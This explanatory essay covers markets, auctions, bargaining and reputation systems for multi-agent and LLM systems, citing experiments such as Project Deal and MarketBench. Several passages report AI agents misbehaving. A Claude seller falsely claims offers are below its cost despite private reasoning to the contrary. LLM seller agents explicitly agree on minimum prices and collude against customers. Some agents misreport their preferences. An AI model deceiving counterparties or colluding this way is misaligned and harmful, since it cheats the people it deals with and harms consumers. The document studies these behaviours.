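Suppose a warehouse has 8 hours of charging time to allocate, and its robots request 20 − 2*p* hours at price *p*. At a price of 2 they request 16 hours, 8 too many. The warehouse raises the price by α for each excess hour, without needing to know why any robot has to charge. If α is 0.25, the price rises to 4, then 5, then 5.5, and approaches 6, where the robots request exactly 8 hours.

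In Wellman's program, WALRAS, agents submit the amount of each good they would buy or sell at every possible price, and a separate auction for each good calculates the price that balances supply and demand. A new price for one good may change how much agents want of another, so they revise their bids until the bids stop changing. In the resulting allocation, no agent can do better without another doing worse.

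The process may never settle if agents use goods together. If a robot needs both a charger and a lift, a higher price for the lift also reduces its demand for charging. Wellman could guarantee that the process would settle if a rise in one price never reduced demand for other goods. The theory also requires agents to take prices as given, but a large buyer could gain by demanding less to push the price down. Wellman could program his agents not to do this, but nobody can program every agent in an open system.

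### An auction that makes honesty pay

Suppose three agents can do a job at costs of 5, 7 and 9. If the lowest bidder receives the amount it bid, the cheapest agent does best by guessing its rivals' costs and bidding just under 7. A second-price auction removes this guesswork by paying the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid. If all three bid their true costs, the cheapest agent wins, receives 7 and makes a profit of 2.

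The agent with a cost of 5 cannot do better than bidding 5. If it bid 6, it would still win and be paid 7, but if it bid 8, it would lose the job. The agent with a cost of 7 could win by bidding 4, but it would be paid 5 and lose 2. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it is paid, so it has no reason to misstate its cost. The buyer pays 2 more than the job costs the winner, in return for learning which agent can do it most cheaply.

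### When the winner may fail

The auction treats the winner as certain to finish the job. Suppose instead that the winner might fail, and that the job is worth 10 to the buyer if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Agent A succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of 3, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6. Agent B has a cost of 2 and claims a probability of 0.95, so it appears to be worth 7.5, but it actually succeeds half the time and is worth 3. If the buyer believes both agents, it picks B.

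Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2013) solve this in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* by making payment depend on the outcome. When a job is worth *V* and the best rival offers an expected value of *W*, the winner receives *V* − *W* if it succeeds and pays *W* if it fails.

If B wins with its false claim, *W* is 6, so B receives 4 for success and pays 6 for failure. Its expected profit is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 − 2 = −3. If B is honest, A wins and *W* is 3. A then expects a profit of 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 − 3 = 3. Each winner's expected profit equals its own true value minus its rival's claimed value, so an agent gains from winning only if it is the better choice.

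The scheme does not help if B sincerely but wrongly believes it will succeed 95% of the time. B then expects a profit of 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 6 − 2 = 1.5, bids as before, and wins. The payments remove B's reason to lie about its success rate, but they cannot correct its estimate. The buyer could consult other agents that have dealt with B, but *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) points out that agents often judge performance by different standards.

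The buyer also needs a way to enforce deals, so that it can collect 6 from an agent that has failed. Porter and colleagues prove that when jobs depend on one another, no mechanism meeting their other requirements can make honesty an agent's best strategy regardless of what the other agents report. They offer one in which honesty is best if the others are honest too.

### Can language models price their own work?

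*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six language models to predict whether they would fix each of 93 software faults on the first attempt and how many tokens they would use. It then compared the predictions with actual attempts.

| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
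| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The six models did the work about equally well but differed widely in confidence. All underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. Only the two Claude models predicted their success better than a forecast that used the average success rate for every task. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may predict their success and token use more accurately.

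To see what these errors would cost, Fradkin and Krishnan turned each prediction into a bid. If a failure costs the agent $2, it breaks even at a price of

(token cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*

where *p* is its stated chance of success. Leaving out token costs, GPT-5.2's average confidence gives a bid of $1.16, whereas its real success rate would justify $0.48. Each model bid alone against a random price of up to $1, so GPT-5.2 won only 5.4% of the time. It earned 0.6 cents per task, compared with 38.5 cents if it had known which tasks it could do. Gemini's confidence gives a bid of $0.15. It won 84.6% of the time and earned 30.3 cents, more than any other model. Overconfidence paid in this test because every model could do most of the tasks and no bidder could take work from a better one.

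Telling the models their past success rates raised their average stated chance of success from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual rate of 79.0%. Their average profit hardly changed, going from 8.5 to 8.2 cents. Their estimates still didn't identify which tasks they would fail.

Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market in which the six models competed for 50 of the tasks. If the winner failed, the task went to a different model for a second attempt.

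| Who chose the model | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market | 29 |
| Market, run again | 23 |
| Market, with models told their past record | 28 |
| GPT-5.2-pro as central manager | 27 |
| Nobody: GPT-5.2 did every task | 24 |

The two runs of the same market differ as much as any two rows in the table, so the experiment cannot show which method is best. The second run did worse mainly because Gemini bid aggressively and won jobs that other models would have done better. Better tools mattered more than any of this. GPT-5.2 solved 37 of the 50 tasks when it could run tests and revise its work. Fradkin and Krishnan want developers to train models to assess themselves and markets to add reputation systems and escrow.

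Poor self-assessment may matter less when a model only has to compare jobs. In an experiment in *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), a language model estimated how much extra spending would improve the quality of each part of a project, and an ordinary algorithm then divided the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting a model divide the budget directly, especially when money was tight. If a model underestimates every cost by the same factor, the budget can still be divided about right, but a bid based on those estimates would lose money.

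### The Harvard agent economy

In *Economy of Minds* (2026), Qi, Su and colleagues at Harvard gave each agent a fixed bid instead of asking it for estimates. Each agent also has an account of virtual money. All the agents use the same language model, but they have different prompts, which describe when to act and what to do. At every step of a problem, each agent decides whether its skills apply. The highest bidder among the agents with applicable skills takes the step and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that completes the problem collects the reward.

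Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator 5 and a checker 8, and a correct answer earns the checker 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 5 from the calculator, which receives 8 from the checker. The planner and calculator each gain 3 and the checker gains 2. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 8 while the other two still gain. But if the answers keep being wrong, the checker goes bankrupt and the calculator loses its buyer.

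Agents also pay rent between problems. The system deletes those that run out of money and adds corrected versions of them, along with slightly altered copies of the richest agents. It sets each new agent's bid just above its rivals' so that the agent gets at least one chance to act. The bid never changes after that, so it does not depend on the problem at hand.

On a set of mathematics problems, a population of agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B started at 15.9% correct and reached 43.9% on average and 57.0% in its best run. The average was below the 51.9% scored by a single agent using the same model. The population's starting score was low partly because each agent could write only about 128 tokens at a time, a limit the single agent did not have. But the population had adapted to practice problems, while the single agent's score is just the model's officially reported one.

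The results were better on questions about company finances, where Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the economy to see what each contributed.

| Version | Average correct | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

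Auctions added 4.5 points on average, much less than replacing and copying agents did. The economy seems to have helped mainly by scoring prompts, which let the system select which ones to keep. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the populations had only 10 to 17 agents and that the team plans to compare them with stronger single models at equal computing budgets.

### Matching without prices

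Societies allocate some things, such as school places and donated kidneys, without selling them. Instead, participants rank their options, and a matching mechanism applies fixed rules to the rankings. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested five mechanisms with agents running on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five applicants sought five places, which the prompts described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. Every agent knew the others' preferences, which made lying about its own as easy as possible.

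The rules determine whether an agent can gain by lying about its preferences. Suppose agents A and B both want job X most, and A has priority for it. B's second choice is job Y, which is C's first choice, but B has priority over C for it. Under the Boston mechanism, acceptances are final. If B honestly applies to X first, C already has Y by the time B is rejected, so B does better by pretending to prefer Y. Under deferred acceptance, C holds Y only provisionally and is replaced when B applies, so B loses nothing by being honest.

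| Mechanism | How it works | Can an applicant gain by lying? | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Acceptances stay provisional until the end | No | Nearly always honest |
| Random serial dictatorship | Applicants choose in random order | No | 99–100% honest |
| Top trading cycles | Applicants trade their priority at one place for another | No | Less honest, especially Gemini |
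| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Reruns deferred acceptance without applications that only blocked others | Sometimes | Mostly honest, and lies often backfired |
| Boston | Acceptances are final | Yes | Often lied, and often gained by it |

Hoshino and colleagues preregistered seven predictions, of which four held, two held in part and one failed. As predicted, mechanisms gave better results than letting the agents negotiate freely. A match is stable if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches at least 86% of the time in every setting, whereas negotiation between randomly chosen pairs never exceeded 60%. Negotiation did better when applicants could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings it produced stable matches almost every time.

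As predicted, agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance, with 95% reporting their true rankings, compared with about 55% of people in an earlier experiment. The failed prediction concerned the efficiency-adjusted version, under which 87% of agents were honest, compared with about 70% of people. Agents had been expected to exploit that version more than people do.

Top trading cycles was the main exception to the theory. Lying can never help an applicant under its rules, yet Gemini agents lied more under it than under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where lying sometimes helps. They may have misunderstood the procedure or overthought their strategy. Agents were also less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same.

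Some agents named the mechanism and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither. They may have recalled published theory rather than worked out the answer, and might be less reliable under unfamiliar rules. Hoshino and colleagues also caution that their markets were small and used fixed preferences.

### When a market beats a manager

A market has an advantage when bidders know something about a particular job that a manager doesn't. Fradkin and Krishnan show this with a model of two agents. Suppose a job is worth 10. A cheap agent costs 1 and can do half of all jobs, while a better one costs 3 and can do 80%, independently of the first. A manager that knows only these averages earns 8 − 3 = 5 per job on average by always using the better agent, and the same by running both at once. If each agent knows which jobs it can do, a market uses the cheap agent for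 half the jobs and the better one for another 40%, earning an average of 0.5 × 9 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.3.

Much of that advantage disappears if the manager can check results. It would get 6.5 by trying the cheap agent first and calling in the other only after a failure. Bidding gains nothing if the agents know only their averages.

Agents that cannot judge their own chances of success can learn to bid from experience. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built a market at Google DeepMind in which each agent buys a partly solved problem, works on it and sells it to the next. A small neural network sets each agent's bids and learns from the agent's profits and losses.

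| Task | Market | Central controller, same model | Central controller, stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research across separate news and reference sources | 73.4% | 48.4% | 78.8% |
| Questions that need facts from two documents | 85.0% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 72.6% | not tested |

In the research task, the market cost about a tenth as much as the stronger model. In the two-document task, it cost about eight times as much as a central controller using the same model, for almost the same accuracy. Most of that cost came from using a language model to score each agent's relevance, which also meant the market was not fully decentralised. With a different algorithm for learning to bid, the market's success rate in the research task fell to 40.0%, below that of the central controller.

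Markets need competition at every step. When only one agent could take the next step in a simulated chain of translations, it bid almost nothing, because nobody could outbid it. The agent before it then earned too little to cover its costs and went bankrupt. That left its own suppliers with fewer buyers, and eventually the whole market collapsed. The agent without competitors had the same power as robot B in the warehouse before C learned to lift. All the bidding methods that Gemp and colleagues tried worked when each step had four competitors. A manager does not face this problem if its workers cannot refuse a job or set a price. It can also have several workers search at the same time, whereas this market handles only one step at a time.

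## Bargaining: Anthropic's Project Deal

An auction finds a price by making bidders compete. An agent with only one possible partner has to bargain instead. Suppose a seller will accept $30 or more for a lamp, and a buyer will pay up to $50. Economists call these limits reservation values. Any price between them leaves both better off than no deal, and together they gain a surplus of $20. A price of $40 splits it evenly. A dependence network would show that each agent needs the other, but not how they will divide the surplus.

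The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950. The two should choose the price that maximises the product of their gains, each measured against what that party would get without a deal. At a price of *p*, the product is

(*p* − 30)(50 − *p*)

which is 100 at $40, 75 at $45 and zero at either limit.

### Alternatives and patience

Suppose a second buyer offers the seller $40. A deal with the first buyer has to beat that offer, so only $10 of surplus is left to divide, and an even split makes the price $45. The seller gets $5 more because the second buyer gives it power over the first, much as robot A in the warehouse gained from having a second robot that could lift.

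Some economists think this calculation overrates the second offer. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue in *An outside option experiment* that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would otherwise take it. The seller was going to get $40 anyway, so it gains nothing by leaving for $40, and the price stays at $40. An offer of $44 would raise the price to $44, just enough to keep the seller from leaving, whereas splitting the remainder would give $47. Their prediction did well against the conventional one in an experiment.

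The second buyer's offer may not be credible either, if that buyer could do better elsewhere. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (Rong and Tang, 2026) therefore defines a party's outside option as what it would get in a stable version of the market where it could not trade with its current partner.

Patience also affects the price. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied agents that take turns making offers and want to agree because delay is costly or talks might break down. As that pressure becomes negligible, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. When delay matters, the more patient side does better. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of the seller's gain by 5% and of the buyer's by 10%. If the seller makes the first offer, it can claim

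(1 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 69%

of the surplus, for a price of about $43.79. The buyer accepts its 31% because it could get only 34% by refusing and making the next offer, and after the delay that would be worth no more to it. Wolitzky (2022), in *Lecture 18*, defines bargaining power as the share of the value created that a party keeps, so here the seller has more than twice as much as the buyer.

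### Agents that traded real belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025, where Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend.

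The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software called on them in random order, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They negotiated in ordinary language without a fixed protocol, and could not consult their owners.

The agents agreed on 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to exchange the goods. One employee's agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

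### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. In two, including the one whose deals were carried out, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so the researchers could compare how the same person or item did with each model. In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

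| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The average price was about $20, so a better agent was worth roughly an eighth of that to the buyer or seller. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they might overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

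One sale suggests that skill at bargaining can sometimes bring power. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Skill alone is not power, because the other side can still refuse. An agent that convinces a buyer that it won't go below $60 is using influence. But an agent that uses its skill to find rival buyers gains power, because it can turn any one of them away.

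Instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but almost entirely because those sellers had named higher asking prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a similar advantage in simulated supply chains. When two models from the same family negotiated, they always reached a deal, and the more capable one took the larger share whether it was buying or selling. This was mainly because it was willing to negotiate for longer, as the theory of alternating offers would suggest. When the models came from different developers, capability alone did not determine which got more. Project Deal compared only two Claude models,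 so its price differences may not carry over to a market with agents from several companies.

### Who noticed

The employees rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. The employees also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.345).

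The survey covered so few people that it could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. But the employees saw their results from all four markets side by side, so they were better placed to notice a difference than ordinary customers. A customer with one agent never finds out what another would have achieved. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents may not realise they are losing out, and calls for more research on whether inequality could grow unnoticed in this way.

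In Project Deal, 46% of the volunteers said they would pay for such a service. The volunteers were colleagues spending money the company had given them. Businesses would have stronger reasons to exploit each other's agents, for instance by tricking them into revealing their owners' price limits.

### Secret limits and lost deals

An agent needs to know its owner's limit, but the other side can exploit that figure. If the lamp's buyer learns that the seller would take $30, it has less reason to offer $40. But keeping limits secret can also prevent a deal. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It applies when a buyer and a seller know only their own limits and the ranges of possible limits overlap. No trading rules can then meet four conditions at once: every worthwhile sale happens,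 honesty is each side's best policy, both sides are willing to take part, and no outside subsidy is needed.

In an experiment from *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer would pay up to 26.6, but they made no deal. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Each time, the seller replied that the offer was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would bring a profit.

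Erdogan and colleagues varied what agents knew about each other while keeping the rules and instructions the same. They tested ten models, mostly by having copies of the same model negotiate with each other. In single sales, each agent always knew its own limit. Some were also told whether a mutually profitable price existed, and others learned the other side's exact limit.

The researchers scored each sale with a version of Nash's product that gives 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. The lamp would score 1 at $40, 0.75 at $45 and 0.19 at $49. When negotiations were capped at four messages, giving GPT-5.1 agents exact limits instead of the vaguer hint raised the share that ended in a deal from 70% to 93.3%. But the average score of completed deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, because one side took most of the surplus. With a cap of six messages, exact limits improved the overall score for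 seven of the ten models.

### The last offer

The agent that started often took most of the surplus. The rules gave it this power, whatever its skill or alternatives, because the final message could only accept or reject, so the starting agent also had the last chance to make an offer. With two messages, it made the only offer, and the other agent had to accept it or get nothing. GPT-5.1 sellers that knew both limits kept 97.3% of the surplus when they made that offer and 0.4% when the buyer made it. For the lamp, those shares would mean prices of $49.46 and $30.08.

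Exact information helped an agent little if it could not make an offer. In all ten models, a seller that alone knew both limits and made the only offer gained more than it did with the vaguer hint. In nine of the ten, the same knowledge left the seller no better off if the buyer made the offer instead.

Several models reached more balanced deals with more messages. GPT-6 Sol's average score for completed deals under full information rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six. But Grok 4.7 sellers that started the negotiation still kept 98.7% of the surplus with six messages.

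### When knowing more destroys value

A sale has a fixed surplus, but when agents swap several goods, the total gain depends on which swap they choose. Suppose A has two units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55. B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5. Erdogan and colleagues used these values, among others.

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
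|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 X | 1 Y | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 X | 2 Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| 1 X | 2 Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |

Swapping two X for two Y creates the most value. If A knows only that B prefers X, it cannot tell whether B would give up two Y for one X. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain 85 from that trade, so it has reason to demand it. A then gains 45 more than in the two-for-two swap, and B gains 95 less.

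Agents could also lose value in auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. Software matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. If the lamp's seller asks $45 and its buyer bids $35, they lose the whole $20 and cannot try again. With exact limits, sellers running on every model set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten bid further below the most they would pay.

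The table shows what share of the maximum total gain some of the models achieved. Agents given rankings knew only the order of the others' preferences or limits.

| Setting | Model | Rankings only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps of two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swaps of two goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swaps of two goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swaps of two goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
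| Auctions | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auctions | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auctions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auctions | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly the best swaps from rankings alone, so exact values mainly helped them demand more. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna had more room to find better swaps. Good swaps are harder to find with ten goods, which explains why exact values became more useful in that case, improving results for nine of the ten models.

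A designer can also give the exact values to a third agent, which proposes a swap that the two traders can only accept or refuse. In a test with four models, this came close to the greatest possible gain. When the third agent had less information, the traders did better negotiating directly.

The agents had exact, fixed values and ran at low reasoning effort. The experiments did not measure how much a model's answers to the same input vary. Erdogan and colleagues want studies with real-world data and deployed agents, and tests of selective disclosure in new markets and between new pairs of models.

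### A labour market for agents

In the sales described so far, bargaining ends when the two sides agree on a price. A buyer has more power if it can decide how much to pay after the work is done. *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes Diagon, a simulated labour market of 25 agents from five model families. In each round, every agent received two tasks and had to hire others to do them. Bidders proposed a price and an approach. Once the work was finished, the employer decided whether to pay the full price or as little as half.

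A worker that agreed to $10 could therefore end up with $5. Both sides' payment records were public, and a worker's only protection was to check beforehand how much the employer had usually paid. After every six rounds, the software removed the poorest agent and copied the richest, but the copy did not inherit the original's reputation.

The agents in this market ended up with 3.2 times the wealth of agents that did all their own tasks. The two setups also used different methods of judging and paying for work, so trade may not explain the whole gap.

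A few agents won a disproportionate share of the contracts, but they did not shut the others out. The Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one agent has everything, was 0.39 for contracts with trade and 0.28 without it. Wealth was more equal with trade, at 0.33 compared with 0.42. The agents formed more trading links over time, and about a third of those in the poorest quarter after six rounds had left it by round 24.

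About 42% of transactions ended in disputes. Employers could tell excellent work from obvious failures but were poor at judging anything in between. Telling agents to be honest increased disputes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to franker criticism of poor work.

When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, the share of trade between families fell from 86% to 67%. An agent that trades mostly within its own family has fewer alternatives and may miss the specialist best suited to a task. Liu and colleagues tested each of these changes in a single run. They suggest, as hypotheses to test, that designers invest in ways to check quality, build markets around specialised skills and keep agents diverse.

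### Sellers that stop competing

Sellers can also bargain with each other at their customers' expense. In the same 2026 study as the conflict between coding agents, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell identical goods and told each to maximise its own profit. Each paid a wholesale price of 10. In this kind of market, which economists call Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

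Suppose four sellers, whose goods cost them 10 each, share 100 customers who will each pay up to 20. If all four charge 20, each earns 250 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 gets every customer and earns 900 that round, but if the others respond by cutting their prices to 10, nobody earns anything afterwards. Undercutting pays if three rounds or fewer remain, counting the current one. With four or more, the seller earns at least 1,000 by keeping its price at 20. An agreement to charge 20 is an exchange between the sellers, backed by the threat of a price war, and it costs their customers 1,000 a round more than a price of 10 would.

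When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* reports that all the models in another simulation also used a message channel to agree on and enforce minimum prices.

Anthropic's agents matched prices to the penny even without direct messages, by watching a public board of listings. Matching alone does not prove collusion, because strong competition also pushes sellers towards the same price. Anthropic gives no figures for how far prices stayed above cost. But pricing programs can collude without communicating. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes earlier research in which algorithms learned to charge more than competition would allow. When a seller cut its price, the algorithms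 punished it for a limited time, then gradually returned to cooperation.

Anthropic links the collusion to similarity between agents, since copies of one model tend to act alike. A ban on private messages would not remove that similarity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested fines that depend on signs that one firm dominates a product. Such fines might also miss this kind of collusion, because sellers that charge the same price and share their customers equally show no such sign.

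## Keeping deals honest: reputation, contracts and mediators compared

Bargaining settles what two agents owe each other, but either may then take what the other provides and give nothing back. Suppose robots A and B agree to help each other at opposite ends of the warehouse, where neither can see what the other is doing. Each has one spare minute, and spending it on the other's job saves that robot two minutes. The table shows how many minutes each gains, with A's figure first.

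| | B helps | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A cheats | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each gain a minute more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up with 1 minute each instead of 2.

### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is for the same two robots to keep dealing with each other. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another deal after each one, and neither robot ever helps again once the other has cheated. If A always helps, it can expect five deals worth 2 minutes each, or 10 in total. If it cheats straight away, it can expect to gain 3 from the first deal and 1 from each of the other four, or 7 in total. A gains more by cheating only if the chance of another deal is below 50%. The robots must also not know which deal will be their last. If they knew, both would cheat in that one, which would leave them no reason to help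 in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

Reputation extends this to agents that may never meet again. A's next partner can see how A treated the last one and refuses to help if A cheated, so A again expects 10 by helping and 7 by cheating. But a robot that refuses to help a cheat may look like a cheat itself. One solution is to give a robot a bad reputation only if it refuses to help a partner in good standing. Other robots then need to know who its partners were and how those partners had behaved.

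A binding contract can change the payoffs by making a robot that cheats give 2 minutes to a partner that helped. If B helps, A gets 2 minutes by helping and 3 − 2 = 1 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 by helping and 1 by cheating. Helping is then better for A whatever B does, and any transfer above 1 minute would be enough.

A mediator is a third party that acts for any robot that hands over its decision. Suppose the mediator announces that it will make both robots help if both hand over their decisions, but that if only one does, it will give no help on that robot's behalf. If B hands over its decision, A gains 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by acting for itself. If B keeps control, A still loses nothing by handing over, because the mediator will not let B exploit A.

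Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that each of these remedies can make cooperation stable among purely self-interested agents, provided that, for repeated dealing and reputation, the chance of further deals is high enough. But mutual cheating also remains stable, since A gains nothing by being the only one to trust, sign or hand over, so none of the remedies guarantees cooperation.

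### Warning others about cheats

Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, studied how agents that follow a rule can survive among others that don't. They simulated agents that search for food and can attack one another to take it. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, rebuilt the model with 50 agents on a grid of 100 squares. Food belongs to whichever agent is nearest when it appears. Half the agents respect this ownership, and the other half, the cheaters, attack any neighbour that has food and is no stronger than they are.

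A respectful agent remembers who has attacked it while it was eating its own food, and stops respecting that agent's property. In one version of the model, each agent relies on its own experience. In the other, respectful agents also pool their lists of cheaters whenever they meet, unless one has the other on its list. The table shows the strength, or energy, of each group at the end.

| Version | Cheaters | Respectful agents |
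|---|---|---|
| Original, own experience only | 5,973 | 3,764 |
| Original, shared lists | 4,968 | 4,734 |
| Hales, own experience only | 5,329 | 2,870 |
| Hales, shared lists | 4,317 | 3,880 |

Sharing lists of known cheaters closed most of the gap between respectful agents and cheaters in both studies, although the cheaters stayed ahead. Castelfranchi and colleagues report that without sharing, respectful agents never came close to matching cheaters. Even with shared lists, respectful agents continue to suffer losses because each cheater has to attack somebody before anyone can warn the others.

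Hales tried to reduce this problem by having agents judge whole groups, so that one attack gave every member of the attacker's group a bad name. When all the cheaters were in one group and all the respectful agents in another, the respectful agents did better, by 4,559 to 3,730. Swapping a single agent between the groups put the cheaters ahead again, by 4,146 to 3,993. Each group now contained a cheater, so both soon had a bad name and nobody respected anyone's property. A buyer that judged software agents by the company that made them would face the same risk.

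These agents never lie about one another, and a bad reputation is permanent. Real reputation systems have to handle false reports and usually let agents recover from a mistake.

### Keeping score

A running score allows for recovery by giving recent behaviour more weight. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, use the formula

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome

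where the outcome is 1 for a completed trade and 0 for cheating. An agent that starts at 1 and cheats once falls to 0.9, and five honest trades bring it back to 0.94. If it cheats five times in a row, it falls to 0.59. The formula ignores the size of the trade, so an agent can behave well in many small trades and then cheat in a large one, at a cost of no more than 0.1.

Language-model agents can also describe one another in words. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which each agent writes a short assessment of its partner after an encounter, with a score from −1 to 1. The agent also assesses its own standing, decides whether to gossip about the partner, and chooses whether to stay in contact. Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some instructed to care about the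 group and others to look after themselves. The agents faced a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could keep more of the returns than it had agreed to. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
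| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points once agents kept their own assessments, far less than in the 1998 simulation. About 90% of it was positive, so agents seldom used it to warn each other about cheaters. The agents could also drop a bad partner after one encounter, whereas respectful agents on the grid kept running into the same cheaters. Asking agents to reflect on their own standing may itself encourage good behaviour, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of being able to judge others.

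### New names and false identities

A bad reputation score matters only if the agent can't register again under a new name. Under Ng and Shen's formula, an agent whose score has fallen to 0.59 could re-register and start at 1, ahead of an honest agent with a single failed trade. Schulz-Schaeffer had this problem in mind when he argued that someone must hold owners responsible for their agents.

Friedman and Resnick (1999) show in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Suppose a new robot in the warehouse must help in its first deal and gets nothing in return. A robot that cheats gains 1 extra minute, but if it then changes its name, it earns 0 minutes instead of 2 in its next deal. With an 80% chance of a next deal, it expects to lose 1.6 minutes, so it no longer benefits from cheating.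 Unfortunately, honest newcomers also get nothing from their first deal.

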